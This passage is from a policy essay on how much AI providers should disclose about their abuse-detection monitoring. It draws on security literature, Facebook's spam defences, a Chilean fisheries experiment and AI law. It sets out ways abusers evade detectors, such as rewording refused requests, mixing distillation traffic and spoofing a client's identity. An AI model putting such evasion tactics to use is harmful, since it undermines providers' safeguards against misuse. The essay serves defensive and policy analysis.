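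SpamAssassin fits that description, because independent mail servers need its rules to filter their own mail. A frontier AI company runs its own monitoring and can update it directly, so outsiders don't need the exact rules to protect themselves. They might still find gaps the company has missed, but the company can invite some of them to test the system under a confidentiality agreement.

The value of secrecy also depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), compares a covered pit with a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees this happen will step around it and can tell others. If the defender fills in old pits and digs new ones at random, each attack becomes more like a first attack again. Intruders can return many times without learning where the camera is,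 as long as the defender doesn't publish the pictures. *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, also identifies surveillance as a case where Swire thinks secrecy is very useful.

Abusers can find out by trial what an AI provider's classifier blocks, but they get no such feedback when the provider links accounts through payment details, at least until it bans the accounts. Publishing how the provider links accounts therefore gives abusers more new information than describing what the classifier covers. When Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that request metadata had helped it identify MiniMax, it came close to revealing what its hidden monitoring had recorded.

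### Four ways to game a detector

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, treat automated decisions as a series of moves and countermoves, and distinguish four ways in which people game them. Cofone and Strandburg illustrate most of these with a drug smuggler who learns that an algorithm looks for last-minute plane tickets bought with cash:

| Strategy | Example | Similar behavior in AI misuse |
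|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Staying away from places with checks | Sending requests to another model |
| Altered conduct | Buying the ticket early with a credit card | Rewording a refused request |
| Obfuscation | Sending many innocent travelers who fit the profile | Mixing distillation traffic with unrelated requests |
| Altered input | Changing the airline's records | Making an outside coding tool identify itself as Claude Code |

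Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game fewer decisions than organizations claim. They consider obfuscation and altered input too expensive or impractical in most situations. Changing conduct works only if people can easily change a feature that matters. For example, a short applicant can't grow taller after learning that an employer prefers tall people for stocking shelves. They also think a decision-maker can often disclose the features it uses as long as it withholds their weights, as banks and credit bureaus do, because people then don't know which combination of changes would help.

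Most of their examples come from lending, hiring and criminal justice, where a person has one identity and few chances to try again. AI abusers can use many accounts and test combinations that a loan applicant never could. In the cases in the table, abusers have also used all four strategies or something close to them. Withholding the weights therefore probably protects an AI provider less than it protects a bank.

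An organization that wants to keep something secret should be able to explain what people could do with it, as Cofone and Strandburg advise. For example, a vague warning about gaming doesn't justify withholding an error rate that nobody could use to avoid detection.

### Five grades of disclosure

How much a disclosure costs depends on its level of detail:

| What the provider publishes | Who benefits most | Likely loss |
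|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | All users, who need to know the rules | Very little |
| The existence of monitoring | Customers who care about privacy | Very little, though some abusers may move elsewhere |
| Categories of signal | Wrongly flagged users, researchers and other providers | Little if the signals are costly to change, a lot if they aren't |
| Measured performance | Customers, regulators and researchers | Abusers learn which harms the provider detects poorly |
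| Exact features and thresholds | Auditors and other defenders | Most of an incidental signal's value |

A provider should publish the first two in almost every case. Users can't follow rules they don't know, and before customers type anything confidential, they need to know who might read their conversations.

Whether a provider can safely disclose a category of signal depends mostly on how hard it is for abusers to adapt to it. OpenAI loses little by disclosing that it uses account age to estimate a user's age, because users can't easily change how old their accounts are. If a provider disclosed that it looked for a particular prompt template, abusers could change the template the same day. A provider can say that it looks at patterns across accounts, which gives customers a fair idea of what it analyzes without telling abusers which pattern to avoid.

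Publishing measured performance can deter abuse or encourage it. Suppose a fraudster would earn 100 dollars from a job and lose 500 if detected. The job is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20%. If fraudsters assume it is 10% and the provider publishes a true figure of 40%, they should give up. But if the true figure is 10% and they had assumed 40%, publishing it encourages them to take the job. Providers with weak monitoring therefore have the strongest security argument for hiding their results, even though outsiders most need to know about those providers.

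One compromise is to publish averages over broad categories and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. Suppose a provider catches 90% of hacking and 50% of fraud, with equal amounts of each. Publishing only the 70% average would avoid showing fraudsters that they have better odds, but it would also hide the problem from banks that want to know how well the provider stops fraud. The provider could publish the separate figures after improving the weaker detector. It should also report false positives and how it looked for missed cases, because the percentage caught means little without them.

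A provider should share exact features and thresholds only with auditors who can test the system and keep the details secret. It can publish a signal once the signal has stopped working, as Valve did with its check of players' DNS caches. Even then, publishing may hurt the provider if abusers later return to the old trick, as they did in the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, and the provider wants to use the signal again.

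### How Facebook tried to slow attackers down

In 2011, Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described how Facebook detected spam, phishing and fake accounts. Its software made 25 billion checks a day. They divided the contest with attackers into four phases:

- Attack: the abuse has begun, but Facebook hasn't detected it.
- Detect: Facebook has detected the abuse and is preparing a response.
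- Defense: the response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed yet.
- Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it.

Facebook wanted to shorten Attack and Detect and lengthen Defense and Mutate. If the phases repeat, the share of time in which the abuse runs freely is

$$\frac{t_{\text{attack}}+t_{\text{detect}}}{t_{\text{attack}}+t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{defense}}+t_{\text{mutate}}}$$

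Suppose the Attack and Detect phases together take ten hours, and Defense and Mutate together take twenty. The abuse then runs freely a third of the time. Either halving the ten hours or doubling the twenty would cut that to a fifth. Slowing the attacker's reaction can therefore help as much as speeding up the defender's.

To lengthen the Defense phase, Facebook made its responses hard to notice. It left a suspected phishing account's messages visible to the sender but hid them from everyone else. Facebook also tried to mislead attackers who tested whether they were getting through. At Hotmail, by contrast, spammers had watched their own test accounts to see which messages arrived.

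Facebook tried to lengthen the Mutate phase by choosing features that were hard for attackers to change. When phishers disguised their predictable messages with punctuation, formatting and images, Facebook turned to user reports and network addresses, and also looked for the disguises themselves. The attackers then needed botnets and proxy networks to continue. This attack ended, but similar ones kept coming.

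Facebook also valued speed over accuracy. Stein and colleagues preferred a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack would affect 100,000. If the rates apply to the affected users, acting today means 20 false positives instead of 1,000. Engineers could add features and models without restarting the system, and the quickest counters updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Even so, Facebook did not detect one phishing attack until the eighth hour.

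The system could also take no action against a small group of affected users and compare them with everyone else. For example, Facebook could let through some friend requests that its classifier flagged as unwanted and see whether people rejected them. An AI provider could use such a group to estimate how many of its flags were correct, but it would have to let some suspected abuse continue, which would be irresponsible for the most dangerous requests.

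The paper doesn't report how long the phases usually lasted or how much time the hidden responses gained. AI providers would also find it harder to hide a response. Facebook could hide a message from its recipient, but a chatbot's answer goes straight back to the person who might be abusing it. A provider could secretly give a worse answer, as Anthropic first tried to do with some requests about building frontier AI models, but an honest engineer might rely on that answer without knowing anything was wrong.

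### What Chilean fish sellers learned from inspectors

A field experiment in Chile measured the value of unpredictable enforcement. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September, when the fish breed. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency in September 2015 to vary how it inspected street-market stalls. Sellers move between markets on fixed days of the week in groups called circuits.

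The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. In 39 of them, inspectors followed a consistent weekly schedule. In the other 44, the day changed from week to week. Sellers caught with fresh hake faced confiscation and a 200-dollar fine, or about two weeks' earnings. To find out who was still selling it, the researchers sent mystery shoppers who posed as ordinary customers. The table shows how inspections changed the chance that a stall sold hake, compared with sellers who had neither inspections nor an information campaign:

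| Type of inspection | Change in illegal sales | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 percentage points | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | −19.2 percentage points | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 percentage points | 9.5 |
| Once a week | −16.2 percentage points | 9.0 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for unpredictable inspections runs from about 1 to 38 points. Sellers seem to have adapted to regular visits by selling hake in markets and on days they didn't expect inspectors. The evidence for this is weaker, because the agency chose which markets to visit within a circuit.

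Surprisingly, inspections seemed to work better once a week than twice, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that sellers learned about loopholes from each visit. Some hid the hake, often in a cooler. Others put it on ice and claimed they had frozen it before the ban, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. In the model that Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak use, a seller who hides the fish expects to earn

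$$v-\Omega\,\theta\,(1-g)-c$$

Here $v$ is the gain from selling, $\Omega$ is the fine, $\theta$ is the expected chance of an inspection, $g$ is the chance that hiding works, and $c$ is its cost. Suppose the gain is 15 dollars, the fine is 200, and the chance of an inspection is 10%. A seller who sells openly loses 5 dollars on average (15 − 20). If hiding costs 2 dollars and works 70% of the time, the expected fine falls to 6 dollars, and a seller who hides earns 7 dollars on average (15 − 6 − 2). If the chance of an inspection doubled, that seller would still earn 1 dollar. More inspections make selling riskier, but sellers may also learn from them how to raise $g$.

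By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas hid it or claimed it was frozen. After the inspections began, the mystery shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in uninspected markets more than ten kilometers from an inspected one. When the researchers counted only fresh hake on display, inspections alone reduced sales by 17.8 percentage points. When they also counted hidden and frozen hake, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. An AI provider that counted only the abuse its existing signals could detect would overestimate its success in the same way.

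An information campaign aimed at shoppers reduced sales of all hake by about as much, 13.1 points, and didn't lead sellers to hide any. The government later expanded the campaign. AI providers might also be able to reduce demand, for example by warning people who buy cheap access from resellers that the resellers may record their conversations.

The experiment lasted only a month, and the simulations suggest that frequent inspections do better once sellers have little left to learn. The unpredictable schedule also cost more because inspectors had to be available for longer. Software can choose sessions at random without this expense, but people still have to review some of the results.

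### Measures that buy time

Frequent updates to a detector help only if each new version catches abuse that the old one had started to miss, so a provider should add recently missed cases and vary the kinds of evidence it uses.

Using several signals means that abusers can't escape by dropping just one. Suppose each of three signals catches 60% of abuse and flags 1% of legitimate use, and that they make independent mistakes:

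| Rule | Initial recall | Recall after abusers drop one signal | Initial false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal only | 60% | 0% | 1% |
| Any of the three | 94% | 84% | 3% |
| At least two of the three | 65% | 36% | 0.03% |

Flagging a session when any signal appears keeps monitoring robust when abusers learn to avoid one signal, but it triples the false alarms. Requiring two signals nearly eliminates false alarms, but recall drops sharply once abusers adapt this way. A provider could use the broad rule to choose sessions for further checks and the strict rule to decide on automatic bans. The benefits are smaller if the signals tend to miss the same cases.

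Delaying enforcement protects a signal but lets known abuse continue. Suppose five abusers arrive every day, and a signal catches all of them for ten days before it fails. If delaying each ban by a week kept the signal working for 40 days, the provider would catch 200 abusers instead of 50, but the delay would allow 1,400 extra days of abuse (200 × 7). With immediate bans, the signal would miss the other 150 abusers. The delay would therefore reduce total abuse if other methods took more than about nine days to catch each of those 150 (1,400 / 150).

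This calculation treats every day of abuse as equally harmful. That might be reasonable for spam, but one answer about a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of spam messages. A provider should block answers to dangerous requests at once, even though blocking reveals something about how it detects them. The provider can still delay a ban that depends on other evidence, such as links between accounts.

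Random enforcement can also make feedback less informative. If a provider always acts on a signal, one successful attempt suggests that the abuser has avoided it. If the provider acts on a random 20% of detections, a detected attempt still has an 80% chance of getting through. An abuser whose attempts were all detected would need 14 successes in a row before the probability of such a streak fell below 5% ($0.8^{14} = 4.4\%$). But the provider would also let 80% of detected attempts through. Random enforcement makes more sense as an extra layer, with the provider still blocking clear and serious cases every time.

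Purely random checks also find little when abuse is rare. If 100 of a million sessions are abusive, a random 1% sample contains 10,000 sessions and, on average, one case of abuse. Sampling suspicious sessions at a higher rate would make better use of reviewers' time. The provider should still include some unsuspicious sessions, because that is where reviewers can find the abuse its signals miss.

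All these ways of hiding a signal also hurt wrongly flagged users. Someone who loses an account two weeks after an innocent request may have no idea what caused the ban, and a notice that mentions only "a violation of our terms" won't help. The provider can name the broad rule and the approximate period, restore access to the user's own data, and let a person who didn't make the original decision review an appeal, with access to the exact evidence even if the user has none. Users can't challenge evidence they haven't seen, so this is less fair than a full explanation, and providers should reserve it for signals that a full explanation would really damage.

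### What the law requires

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes someone's content or suspends an account for breaking the law or its terms must explain why. It has to state the facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision. The explanation must be as specific as reasonably possible, but it doesn't have to include a detector's weights or thresholds. Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

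Online platforms, which make users' content available to the public, have further duties unless they are small. They must give users at least six months to complain, and they can't decide complaints by software alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. Article 15 of the act requires yearly reports on content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Legislators evidently thought that services could publish some performance measurements without making moderation useless. The act was written with stored and shared content in mind, so it is less clear how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

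Money-laundering law takes the opposite approach. American law bans telling customers about reports of structuring. In Britain, "tipping off" a customer about a report of suspicious activity can lead to up to two years in prison if it is likely to harm an investigation. EU law has a similar ban. These rules apply to banks and certain other businesses, and they don't generally stop an AI company from telling users why it flagged them.

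The two approaches make sense at different stages. The Digital Services Act protects people whom a service has already penalized, while the ban on tipping off protects an investigation that may still be under way. An AI provider could similarly stay silent while it traces linked accounts and give reasons once it bans them.

Laws on frontier AI mostly concern a developer's general safety plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could therefore withhold a detection threshold but would normally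 have to say that it had left something out.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows redactions. Neither law was designed to make companies explain how they detect everyday fraud or spam. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

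The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, participating developers of the most advanced models give their full safety framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office. When needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, they also publish summaries, but can leave out details that would make safeguards less effective. The regulator can therefore examine details that abusers never see, although the public has to trust it to notice when a company is hiding a weak detector.
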